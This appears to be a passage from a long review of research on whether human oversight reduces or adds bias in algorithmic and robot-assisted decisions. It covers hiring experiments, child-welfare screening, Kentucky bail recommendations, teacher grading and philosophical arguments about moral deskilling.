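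The last row of the table shows a guard who trusts the robot more when it flags someone from group A. Researchers call this selective adherence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) describes an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that found it. People relied more on the algorithm's negative judgements when these concerned a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, though they did not follow the algorithm more readily in general. Such review makes the disparity worse than the robot alone would.

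### Job applicants chosen the way the software leaned

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people resist racially biased hiring advice. They recruited US residents through an online platform and had usable data from 528. In each scenario, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three applicants to interview. The 16 occupations ranged from usher to nurse practitioner. Two of the applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group, and all had men's names. The team chose work histories of similar quality for these four, based on earlier ratings by other people. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified and was included to catch participants who were not paying attention.

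Participants had to pick three people, so they could not choose equal numbers from the two main groups, and the team recorded which group got the majority. The recommendations came from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers set. At the moderate level, it favoured either White applicants or the other group as often as three real language models had favoured White applicants in a résumé-ranking test. At the severe level, it recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. Each participant first saw a scenario without AI, then a neutral, a moderate and a severe one in random order.

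After exclusions, the analysis covered 1,526 scenarios. These are the statistical model's estimates for the eight high-status jobs:

| Simulated AI | AI favours White applicants | People favour White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Recommends only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% |
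| Recommends only the other group | 0% | 9% |

For the low-status jobs, too, people softened severe bias only slightly, following it around 85% of the time in either direction. When the AI was neutral or moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations.

The design made the AI's advice easy to accept. The four qualified applicants were about equally good and the simulated AI never recommended the unqualified one, so participants could follow its advice without picking a worse person. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would accept a biased recommendation that was also a bad one. Participants also saw each level of bias only once, so they couldn't look for a pattern over many cases. At the severe level, though, they could see on the screen that both recommended applicants came from the same group, and most still did as the AI suggested.

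Participants who said afterwards that the AI's recommendations had not mattered to them were still swayed by some biased ones. When the severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and job status, their choices shifted by only 4% on average from those made without AI, but when it ran against the stereotypes, they shifted by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the familiar bias was more obvious. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it indicates that reviewers trained only on well-known stereotypes may miss other biases a model has picked up.

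Some participants took an implicit association test before they chose applicants, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status, and many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. According to the paper's abstract, taking the test first can raise the selection of applicants who do not fit the stereotype by 13%. The evidence for that figure is weaker than for the main result, because test order and job status together had a significant effect on choices, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% was significant. The paper also reports no significant interaction between taking the test first and the AI's recommendations. The test may have made people's choices a little less stereotypical without making them better at rejecting biased advice.

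### Professionals who overrode fair and unfair advice alike

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were also real people. Earlier, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money.

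The researchers trained models on these results to predict who would perform or repay well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both out. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with one of the systems. Both systems graded every applicant and showed how each characteristic had contributed to the grade. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid each professional according to how one of the chosen applicants had actually performed.

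The professionals followed the advice far less than Wilson's participants did. Even when the AI's grades for the two applicants were two steps apart, the professionals picked the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. But they were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one.

Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI eliminated the bias against men but did not reduce the bias against Italians. Professionals who used the generic AI favoured men over women and also discriminated against Italians.

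Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low compliance as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, and say they did not observe automation bias. This matters for the correction claim because critics of human review often assume that reviewers fail by agreeing too much. These professionals disagreed with the AI nearly half the time and still let its bias through, because they did not single out the discriminatory advice. They resembled the guard who confirms 50% of flags on both groups. Merely encouraging them to override more often would not have helped.

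The finding of equal compliance has limits. Each professional saw only one system, so it does not show how one person would treat fair and unfair advice side by side. The pay also gave them no reason to reject discrimination. In the researchers' own tests, the generic models were more accurate, at 91% to 92% against about 85% for the fair ones. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. The researchers had warned them about the bias, so ignorance can't fully explain their compliance, and some may have recognised the bias and accepted it.

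Before the choices began, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and those preferences influenced their decisions just as much with an AI as without one. The researchers found no sign of a problem they had feared, that a prejudiced person might use a fair AI as a baseline and discriminate more precisely. In a summary for the public, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

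### Bias that people correct without noticing, or never notice

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found a result more favorable to reviewers. They showed 260 participants scores for job applicants that seemed to come from an algorithm, and let them edit the scores. Some participants saw ethnically biased scores, and about 60% of these did not report noticing the bias when asked directly. However, the group that saw biased scores changed more of them than the group that saw unbiased scores.

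People can apparently correct part of a bias without recognising it as one. Someone who sees two similar applicants with different scores can fix the lower score without asking what the underrated applicants have in common. Participants saw the qualifications next to the scores, so they had independent information, unlike a guard who has only a photograph. Those who edited more were also more likely to notice the bias, while people with a more negative attitude towards the disadvantaged group were more likely to miss it. An organisation that appoints reviewers without considering their attitudes may therefore choose some who are more likely to miss bias against a group they view negatively.

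People can also miss bias in a robot's decisions. In *AI bias in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hitron, Megidish and colleagues (2022) had a small robot moderate debates between a man and a woman. It always gave the man more speaking time and named him the winner. Participants knew that its algorithm had learned from human examples, but only one of them identified the bias, according to *Implications of AI Bias in HRI* (Hitron, Morag and Erel, 2023). Most called the robot fair and attributed its decisions to how well they had debated, sometimes drawing on gender stereotypes. However, they were not reviewers and could not overrule the robot. Participants who see only their own debate also have little way to tell whether the robot favored the man because of bias or because he argued better.

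The 2023 study used the same set-up with 33 pairs of students, who took an implicit association test on gender after the debate. Students whose robot had favoured men showed stronger stereotypes than those whose robot had no preference, and students whose robot had favoured women showed none. The result doesn't show how long these effects last, but if they persist, a reviewer who works beside a biased robot every day may gradually come to share its bias and lose the independent view that the review depends on.

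### Robots that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how people treat a robot's advice. Participants played drone operators. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

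The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and left the decision to them. Without their knowledge, it disagreed with them at random in half of the trials, so the best policy was to ignore it. The first experiment tested 135 people in a laboratory, and the second tested 423 online.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
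| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Almost everyone kept their first answer when the robot agreed with it. When the robot disagreed in the laboratory, people changed their first answer in 61.9% of their decisions about whether to fire.

In the laboratory, participants gave way to a life-sized humanoid robot no more often when it was physically present than when it was projected on a screen. Online, participants reversed 67.9% of identifications with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. These results give some support for applying evidence from hiring software to robots, because they suggest that a body adds little to the influence of the advice, at least when the task is to classify an image.

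The experiments measured overtrust, not group bias. The robot's errors were random, so they did not disadvantage any group, and participants had no disparity to correct. But the experiments do show how easily people abandon their own evidence when it is weak. Participants had seen the symbols themselves and had already committed to an answer. Those who kept their answer had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who switched. People who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more. By the same logic, a guard would probably resist a flag after finding the visitor's name on a list, but give in with only a blurred picture to go on.

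Participants could still tell good advice from bad to some extent. When the robot disagreed with their first answer, they were more likely to switch if that answer was wrong, so they were not simply obeying the robot.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who used an AI's help to check facts in court filings against debtors, such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do slightly worse than people who worked without it. Average accuracy was equivalent, to within two percentage points, across the demographic groups compared. This shows that assisted review can treat groups alike, but the study did not test whether reviewers would catch an AI that favoured one group.

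### Applying the results to people at work

The decisions in these experiments had no real consequences, and people might take more care if they did. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was not meant to model how armed forces choose targets. However, their participants were less willing to give up an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests that they took the scenario seriously. Research on courts provides evidence about decisions with real consequences. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a trial of a risk-assessment tool in which judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Several other studies it covers found that people frequently override such recommendations.

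That figure is lower than Wilson's 90% and much higher than the 7% of cases in which people changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice, in a laboratory study from the same review. But the percentages count different things. If a judge and a tool would agree in 63 of 100 cases anyway, and the tool changes the judge's mind in 7 more, the judge follows it in 70. Holbrook's 58.3% counts only the trials in which the robot disagreed. Over all trials, people changed about 30% of their identifications. We can learn little about a reviewer's independence from a compliance rate unless we also know what the reviewer would have decided alone.

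Scripted AI is a more serious weakness in some of the studies than in others. Holbrook's robot gave worthless advice, but a robot that someone would buy should be right more often than chance, so trusting it would often improve decisions. People who work with a system for months may also learn where it goes wrong. Holbrook's participants never found out whether they had been right, like a guard who never learns why a flagged visitor came. The Joint Research Centre used models trained on real behaviour and still found no extra resistance to the discriminatory one, so scripting can't account for all of the results.

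Experience seems to help less than one might hope. In Wilson's sample, people who had hired or managed staff were no better at resisting the AI. Benk and Miller tested the effect of knowledge on 290 people from Britain, who judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some of them received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations did not significantly change overall accuracy, but people who received them needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present. Participants who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling real themes from false ones, but the amount of evidence they needed fell just as much. These more knowledgeable participants were still amateurs rather than trained professionals, and the puzzles did not involve treating groups fairly. Still, the result shows that reviewers can come to accept weaker evidence while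 their accuracy, the figure a manager is most likely to check, stays the same.

People who explored the evidence without receiving a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got a recommendation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations often bring in AI to avoid human failings and then appoint the same humans to oversee it. It also cites cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and recruiters have sometimes made an AI's shortlist fairer.

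The studies also differ in how biased people's decisions were without AI. Wilson's participants treated the groups about equally when they decided alone. They always completed that scenario first, but the results were much the same in the neutral scenario, which came in random order. The professionals in Italy and Germany already favoured women. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 lay people made simulated parole decisions and showed less sex and ethnic bias when an AI's advice came with a display of its possible bias than when they decided alone. In Kaya and Bogers's data, recruiters who searched by hand scored 0.813 on a measure of gender fairness where 1 means equal treatment, while the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699.

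The same biased system can therefore look harmful in one office and helpful in another. Suppose it shifts 10 of every 100 interviews from women to men. If recruiters would otherwise have invited 50 women and 50 men, the system creates a gap of 20. If they would have invited 60 women and 40 men from an equally qualified pool, it removes a gap of 20, even though the recruiters corrected nothing and the system is just as biased.

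## When human overrides reduce bias and when they add it

An override reduces bias if it falls on the system's unfair errors, and adds bias if it follows the reviewer's own prejudice. A short formula gives the effect on the gap between two groups:

final gap = system's gap + (net change for group A − net change for group B)

The net change for a group is the share of its members that reviewers add to the system's selections, minus the share they remove. The patrol robot in the earlier example flags 12% of visitors from group A and 6% from group B, a gap of 6 points. If the guards clear flagged visitors who make up 5% of group A and 1% of group B, the net changes are −5 and −1 points, and the gap falls to 7 − 5 = 2 points. If they instead clear 1% of group A and 5% of group B, the gap grows to 11 − 1 = 10 points. If the groups are the same size, the guards override the robot equally often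 in both cases.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the guards found the robot's errors. Guards who ignored the robot and stopped every tenth visitor would leave no gap, but they would stop people for no reason. A good test of overrides should therefore measure their accuracy as well as the gap. The most useful field records come from recruitment, child welfare and bail hearings, where software scores people and no robot is involved.

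### Recruiters at Jobindex

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, provides the most favourable evidence. Its recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has shown them 100 candidates at the start of each job. Recruiters can review this list and then search for more people by hand, or skip it and only search. Kaya and Bogers, one of whom works at the company, analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months.

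They calculated selection-rate ratios for the candidates recruiters contacted. To get a figure for the AI alone, they calculated what the ratios would have been if recruiters had contacted the same number of people from the top of the list.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's contact rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |
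| – candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they then found by hand | 0.876 |

The recruiters clearly improved on the AI. On the 37,070 jobs where they checked the list, the AI's top candidates scored 0.710 and the recruiters' own choices 0.854. The extra balance doesn't seem to have led to worse matches, since lists with a higher ratio drew no fewer positive replies from candidates, though Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired.

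It is less certain that recruiters did better with the AI than without it. The paper's text gives the advantage as 0.063, but the two averages, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by only 0.041. Recruiters also chose when to check the list, often according to the industry and how hard the job looked. The AI's own ratio was 0.710 on the jobs they checked and 0.699 on all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 on the jobs they skipped. That difference of about 0.03 doesn't depend on which candidates the recruiters chose, and it is about three-quarters as large as the 0.041 advantage. Recruiters may have done better with the AI only because they checked the list on jobs that were easier to fill evenly.

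Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking through the recommendations improved the later searches. The 0.876 may have a more mechanical cause. If the AI's list contains too many of the well-matched men, a recruiter who has already gone through it will find relatively more women among the remaining candidates.

This result may not apply elsewhere, mainly because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, birth dates and gender from its recruiters. Kaya and Bogers think the recommender may have learned its bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, the software preserved an old prejudice after recruiters had lost the information they needed to act on it. A career history can still hint at someone's gender, but a Jobindex recruiter has much less information than a guard who can see a visitor's face.

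The ratios also compare the people contacted with everyone whose CV was online, whether or not they suited the job, so a ratio below 1 may partly reflect vacancies in trades where few women work. Comparisons within job categories partly correct for this, and men were still over-represented in 85% of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.73 in childcare, where women have 64% of the CVs, but 1.39 in women's favour among executives and board members, where men have 75% of the CVs.

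### Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County

Workers at the child-welfare agency of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports about children to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a risk score for each child. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reported in 2022 that workers using the tool made less racially unequal decisions than the tool would have made by itself. The county then sent the team corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. These are the new figures for reports where workers had a choice:

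| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Compared with using the tool alone, workers' decisions lowered the investigation rate by 17.7 percentage points for Black children and 6.9 points for white children. By the formula above, this narrows the gap by 10.8 points.

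The figures for the tool alone are hypothetical and assume that the county would investigate every child with a high-risk label. A different cut-off would give a different gap. In the same data, if the county had investigated only the children in the very highest band, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. The workers' gap is smaller than the gap under either rule. They investigated Black children 1.16 times as often as white children, compared with 1.36 times under the high-risk-label rule and 1.56 times under the highest-band rule.

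But the gap was already 7.8 points before the tool arrived, so using it hardly made the workers fairer. In aggregate, they seem to have decided much as before. This still supports the correction claim, since they kept most of the tool's disparity out of the final decisions, but it does not show that they identified which recommendations were unfair.

The accuracy figures don't show whether the tool alone or workers using it make better decisions. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers. With the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They also note that an investigation can change what happens to a child, and that workers disagree with the tool's designers about what a good decision is. The gap in accuracy between Black and white children changed less after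 the correction, and was 13.6 points for the tool alone and 5.8 for workers using it.

Better evidence that workers can find errors comes from a period when the tool miscalculated some of the scores it displayed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared these with the correct scores. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were faulty, so they must have relied on what else they knew about the case. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises another of the paper's findings, that after the tool was introduced, more of the families whom workers chose to investigate went on to receive services. However, the faulty scores came from a software error, not racial bias, and a score that clashes with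 the rest of the file is easier to doubt than one that is slightly too high for thousands of Black families.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which giving child protection workers access to an algorithm's risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among children with low scores. The paper suggests that workers had been judging Black children against a stereotype, and that a low score led them to compare the child with other low-risk children instead.

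This result is compatible with the one from Allegheny because the two studies use different baselines. Stapleton and colleagues measured how far people improved on the software's decisions, and *Better Together?* measured how far the software improved on people's decisions. A worker and the software could correct some of each other's errors if the worker ignored a high score that rested on a family's long history with public agencies, but was reassured by a low score that contradicted a first impression.

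### Judges who set lenient advice aside

Bail decisions in Kentucky showed the opposite result. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. A pretrial officer describes the case over the phone and gives a risk level based on a checklist of 12 questions about matters such as past convictions and missed court dates. The judge decides within minutes.

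In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. According to McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, that covered about 90% of cases, but judges had been granting such release in only 32% of them. Judges could still override the recommendation by saying a few words on the phone, as Albright notes in a presentation of the research.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the high-risk cases as a comparison group because they received no recommendation before or after the law. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, the rates were 31% and 30%.

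More Black defendants had high scores, so a gap would have opened even if judges had always followed the advice. Albright estimates that this gap would have been 3.3 points. The actual gap was 9.3 points, and the judges' departures from the advice account for the other 6.

Most of this did not come from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law in their own way, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw mostly white defendants had adopted the new advice more readily. An invented example with two counties shows how that produces a gap:

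| | White defendants given lenient bail | Black defendants given lenient bail |
|---|---|---|
| County X, where the judge is lenient in 60% of cases | 570 of 950 | 30 of 50 |
| County Y, where the judge is lenient in 35% of cases | 175 of 500 | 175 of 500 |
| Both counties | 745 of 1,450 (51%) | 205 of 550 (37%) |

Neither judge favours a group, so an inspector who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong, but the state as a whole has a 14-point gap. The same could happen at a company with patrol robots at many sites if guards in mostly white neighbourhoods were quicker than guards elsewhere to accept a new rule about letting people through.

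It's unclear why the judges responded differently. Albright favors the explanation that a recommendation protects a judge from blame when a released defendant commits a crime, and that judges in more racially mixed counties felt less protected. McKay points out that judges' mistakes come to light only after lenient decisions, because nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved. But the link between judges' responses and the racial make-up of their cases was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether the county was rural, so something else about larger places may be responsible.

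There is some evidence that individual judges treat defendants unequally by race. Albright (2019) analyzed 383,080 decisions about male defendants in an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, and found that differences between judges explained most of the change for low-risk defendants. For moderate-risk defendants, a racial gap appeared after the law even among cases decided by the same judge in the same month. In reporting this result, The Intercept (2020) said judges were more likely to override moderate scores for Black defendants. One possible reason is that "moderate" is vague enough for judges to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's race.

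Albright links this to an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), who asked lay people to predict whether defendants would get into trouble before trial. Seeing a risk score led participants to raise their predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. An experiment can rule out differences between counties as an explanation, while the Kentucky records cannot fully do so. But these participants had no courtroom experience, and their answers did not affect anyone's freedom.

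The racial findings from Kentucky are less settled than the general effect of the recommendation. A later version of the paper, Albright (2025), leaves race out of its main results and estimates that recommendations alone raised lenient bail by 30–40% in borderline cases. The effect also may not have lasted. Law professor Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that judges returned to their previous habits and that more than half of the initial benefit had disappeared by early 2016.

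### A minority of judges who override well

Some reviewers may be good at overriding an algorithm even if the average reviewer is not. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) assessed the overrides of individual bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They counted a release as a mistake if the defendant then missed court or was arrested again.

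A judge who releases few people will see few such mistakes, so a direct comparison would favor harsh judges. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they estimated how many mistakes the algorithm would have made by releasing the 70% with the lowest scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released. They used the records of more lenient judges, which works because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

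Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, although the more accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to an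 out-of-state address. After a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail people who posed little risk.

This is the clearest evidence that an override's value depends on the reasons behind it. It also means an employer can't identify good reviewers by counting their overrides or years of service. A court can eventually check a judge's releases against what the defendants did. The guard's employer would need a similar record of which visitors had a good reason to be there, but the people guards turned away would be missing from it.

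New arrests are an imperfect test of a judge's decisions because they depend partly on where the police patrol. A judge whose decisions closely match the arrest record could still be reproducing a bias in policing.

### Advice that fits what the reviewer already believes

Reviewers can also add bias by accepting advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which is called selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found this in an experiment where the advice was a prediction of a teacher's performance. The effect did not differ significantly between predictions from an algorithm and those from a human expert. The bias therefore came from the person reading the advice, and replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not have removed it.

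These participants were ordinary citizens. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, the effect did not appear. They ran the repeat soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants' training or experience could explain the result just as well, and the original effect may be weaker than it first seemed. The evidence supports treating selective adherence as a risk in some groups of reviewers, not as a general habit of officials.

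A related study, *‘Just like I thought’*, tested Dutch police officers on a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers who judge advice this way will reject a faulty recommendation if it feels wrong, but if their intuition is biased, they will also reject fair advice that conflicts with it.

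### Harsh marks that teachers left standing

Teachers in Greece faced a simpler task, in which the right answer was on the screen. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark and let them revise it. They told some participants that an AI had given the mark and others that a person had, and separately varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 working teachers took part and describes one exercise in which four of five parts were ticked as correct. The work was worth eight points but came with a mark of five.

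Goulas and colleagues measure the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's revised mark and the mark the work deserves. For work originally marked too harshly, the gap was 22% larger when the mark was labelled as AI-generated, as The Educator reports in *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. For work marked too leniently, the label made no significant difference.

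The 22% is a relative figure. If teachers left a student 1 point short after correcting a colleague's mark, they would leave the student 1.22 points short after correcting an AI's. It does not mean teachers missed 22% of the errors or that marks were 22% too low. The "fairness" measure also does not capture differences between groups, because every teacher saw the same work.

Teachers' weaker correction of harsh AI marks could still create a difference between groups. If an AI marked students from one group three points too low and everyone else correctly, teachers would remove less of that group's penalty than if a harsh colleague had imposed it. Teachers' general distrust of AI did not protect students either, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) have registered a trial, *Teacher Biases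 and AI*, that may provide a more direct test. It attaches different students' names to identical work and measures the gap in marks.

### Conditions that separate the cases

The three field records let us compare people deciding alone, the system's advice followed exactly, and people who had the advice but could override it.

| | People alone | Advice alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
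| Jobindex: women's contact rate ÷ men's (1 is equal) | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.854 |
| Allegheny: extra share of Black children investigated | 7.8 points | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Kentucky: extra share of white defendants given lenient bail | about 1 point | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |

The last column never lies between the other two, as it would if people simply split the difference between their own judgement and the advice. In Denmark and Allegheny County the combination was slightly fairer than either part alone, and in Kentucky it was much less fair than both.

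The favourable cases are most clearly alike in that the reviewers had independent information. Jobindex recruiters could search the whole database, and Allegheny workers had the report about the child. But Kentucky's judges also heard about the charge and the defendant's history, and the Greek teachers had all the information they needed. Extra information makes good overrides possible, but it also gives reviewers more grounds for bad ones, as the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city show.

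More time seems to help, although no one in these field studies varied it on purpose. Among Jobindex recruiters who skipped the AI's list, the ratio rose from 0.687 for candidates they saw in the search results to 0.813 for those they contacted, which suggests that closer attention favoured women. The company tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may be why the ratio varied from month to month. Kentucky's judges had a few minutes per case, and a guard with a visitor at the gate may have less.

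Expertise is a less convincing explanation, because recruiters, judges and teachers are all professionals, yet their results range from good to worse than chance. At Jobindex, differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, perhaps because they all used the same search engine and saw the same restricted information. Individual differences were large among the mid-Atlantic judges, who could consider any information they liked. How an organisation sets up the task may therefore matter more than whom it appoints.

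The good result at Jobindex is consistent with the idea that hiding group membership helps, but hiding it can't be essential, because Allegheny's workers narrowed the gap in a system that records each child's race. It also wouldn't have prevented most of the disparity in Kentucky, because a judge who is equally strict with everyone in a racially mixed county contributes to the statewide gap without knowing any defendant's race. Hiding a visitor's face from the patrol robot's remote guard would remove one way for prejudice to affect the guard's decision, but it would also remove the guard's best chance of recognising a resident.

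People were free to disagree with the recommendations in every case, so that freedom can't explain why the results differ. Jobindex recruiters could ignore the AI, and they improved on it. Kentucky's judges needed only a few words to depart from the recommendation, and they made its effects less equal. Participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues could reject the AI's biased suggestions but mostly followed them.

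Whether overrides reduce or add bias may also depend on the kind of decision. In Allegheny County, the tool used alone would have subjected many more Black families to investigation, and workers held back. In Kentucky, the law offered release without payment to nine defendants in ten, and judges used their discretion to decide who received this benefit. Before the law, most defendants of both races had faced money bail, so there was little leniency to distribute unequally. A similar disparity could arise at a company that introduces a robot to let most visitors in without questions, if guards at some gates go on questioning everyone. The company would notice only if it had recorded what its guards did before the robot arrived and kept the robot's original recommendations alongside the guards' decisions.

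## Why delegating decisions to robots is said to erode moral agency

Suppose engineers repair the patrol robot so that it treats both groups of visitors fairly, leaving its guard no bias to correct. Several philosophers argue that delegating the decision would still do moral damage. Some worry about the people who stop deciding, some about the people affected by the decisions, and some that no one can answer for the result. They wrote mostly about weapons, courts and government offices, so the gate examples below apply their arguments to a case they did not discuss.

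### From moral agents to moral patients

A moral patient is a being that can suffer harm and to which others owe moral duties, but which does not take charge of its own moral life. Many animals are moral patients only, while adult humans are both patients and agents. Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, argues that robots will push people towards the patient's role. He does not think people will lose their status as moral agents. But he compares agency to a muscle, which people can use more or less and which may waste away. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

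1. Anything that suppresses our moral agency and makes us act more like moral patients threatens some of the foundational values of our civilisation.
2. We have good grounds for expecting robots and AI to do this, both as they are now and as they develop further.
3. Therefore, we have good grounds for thinking that robots and AI threaten those values.

To support the first premise, Danaher points out that the ancient Greeks saw a good life as developing traits such as courage and honesty, and that liberal states give citizens rights because they can direct their own lives.

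The second premise is harder to defend. Losing decisions to machines in one area does little damage if people exercise their agency elsewhere, and Danaher accepts that someone freed from a miserable job may exercise more of it. He therefore has to show that machines are taking over decisions in several areas. He names paid work, government and private life, where software already matches couples and prompts people to work out.

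In Danaher's example from government, the human in the loop is an official who refuses someone welfare because an algorithm has indicated possible fraud. If the official doesn't understand the basis for the recommendation and is unable or unwilling to question it, Danaher considers the official little more than a "rubber stamp". By this standard, a guard who approves flags without reading them is an example of the problem, even though the company employs the guard as a safeguard.

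One objection is that delegation frees people for other moral work. A guard who no longer has to watch the gate could settle a quarrel between neighbours or sit with a resident who has had a fall. Danaher replies that this helps only if machines don't take over the other work too, so his conclusion depends on a forecast about nearly every part of life. Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, objects that Danaher has not shown that people will rely on AI so heavily. That seems right, since Danaher shows how agency could shrink in all three areas but not that people would let it happen. His point about rubber stamps doesn't need the forecast, though, because a guard who only confirms flags exercises little moral agency at work, even if he or she exercises more elsewhere.

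### Moral skill without practice

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, makes a more specific argument about soldiers. She warns of moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Virtues such as courage and compassion require moral skill, the practical ability to see what a situation calls for.
2. People acquire this skill only by making such decisions repeatedly and learning from their mistakes and from people with more experience.
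3. Autonomous weapons take over decisions about whom to attack, when, and with how much force.
4. Unless soldiers practise elsewhere, they will therefore lose the skill, and the virtues that depend on it.

Vallor assumes for the sake of argument that machines will decide as well as people or better. She still thinks the loss would matter, just as many people would regret it if nobody could make beautiful objects by hand any more. She also argues on practical grounds that soldiers who fight with restraint remain part of a moral community with civilians and even their enemies, and that wars fought without restraint leave distrust that lasts for generations.

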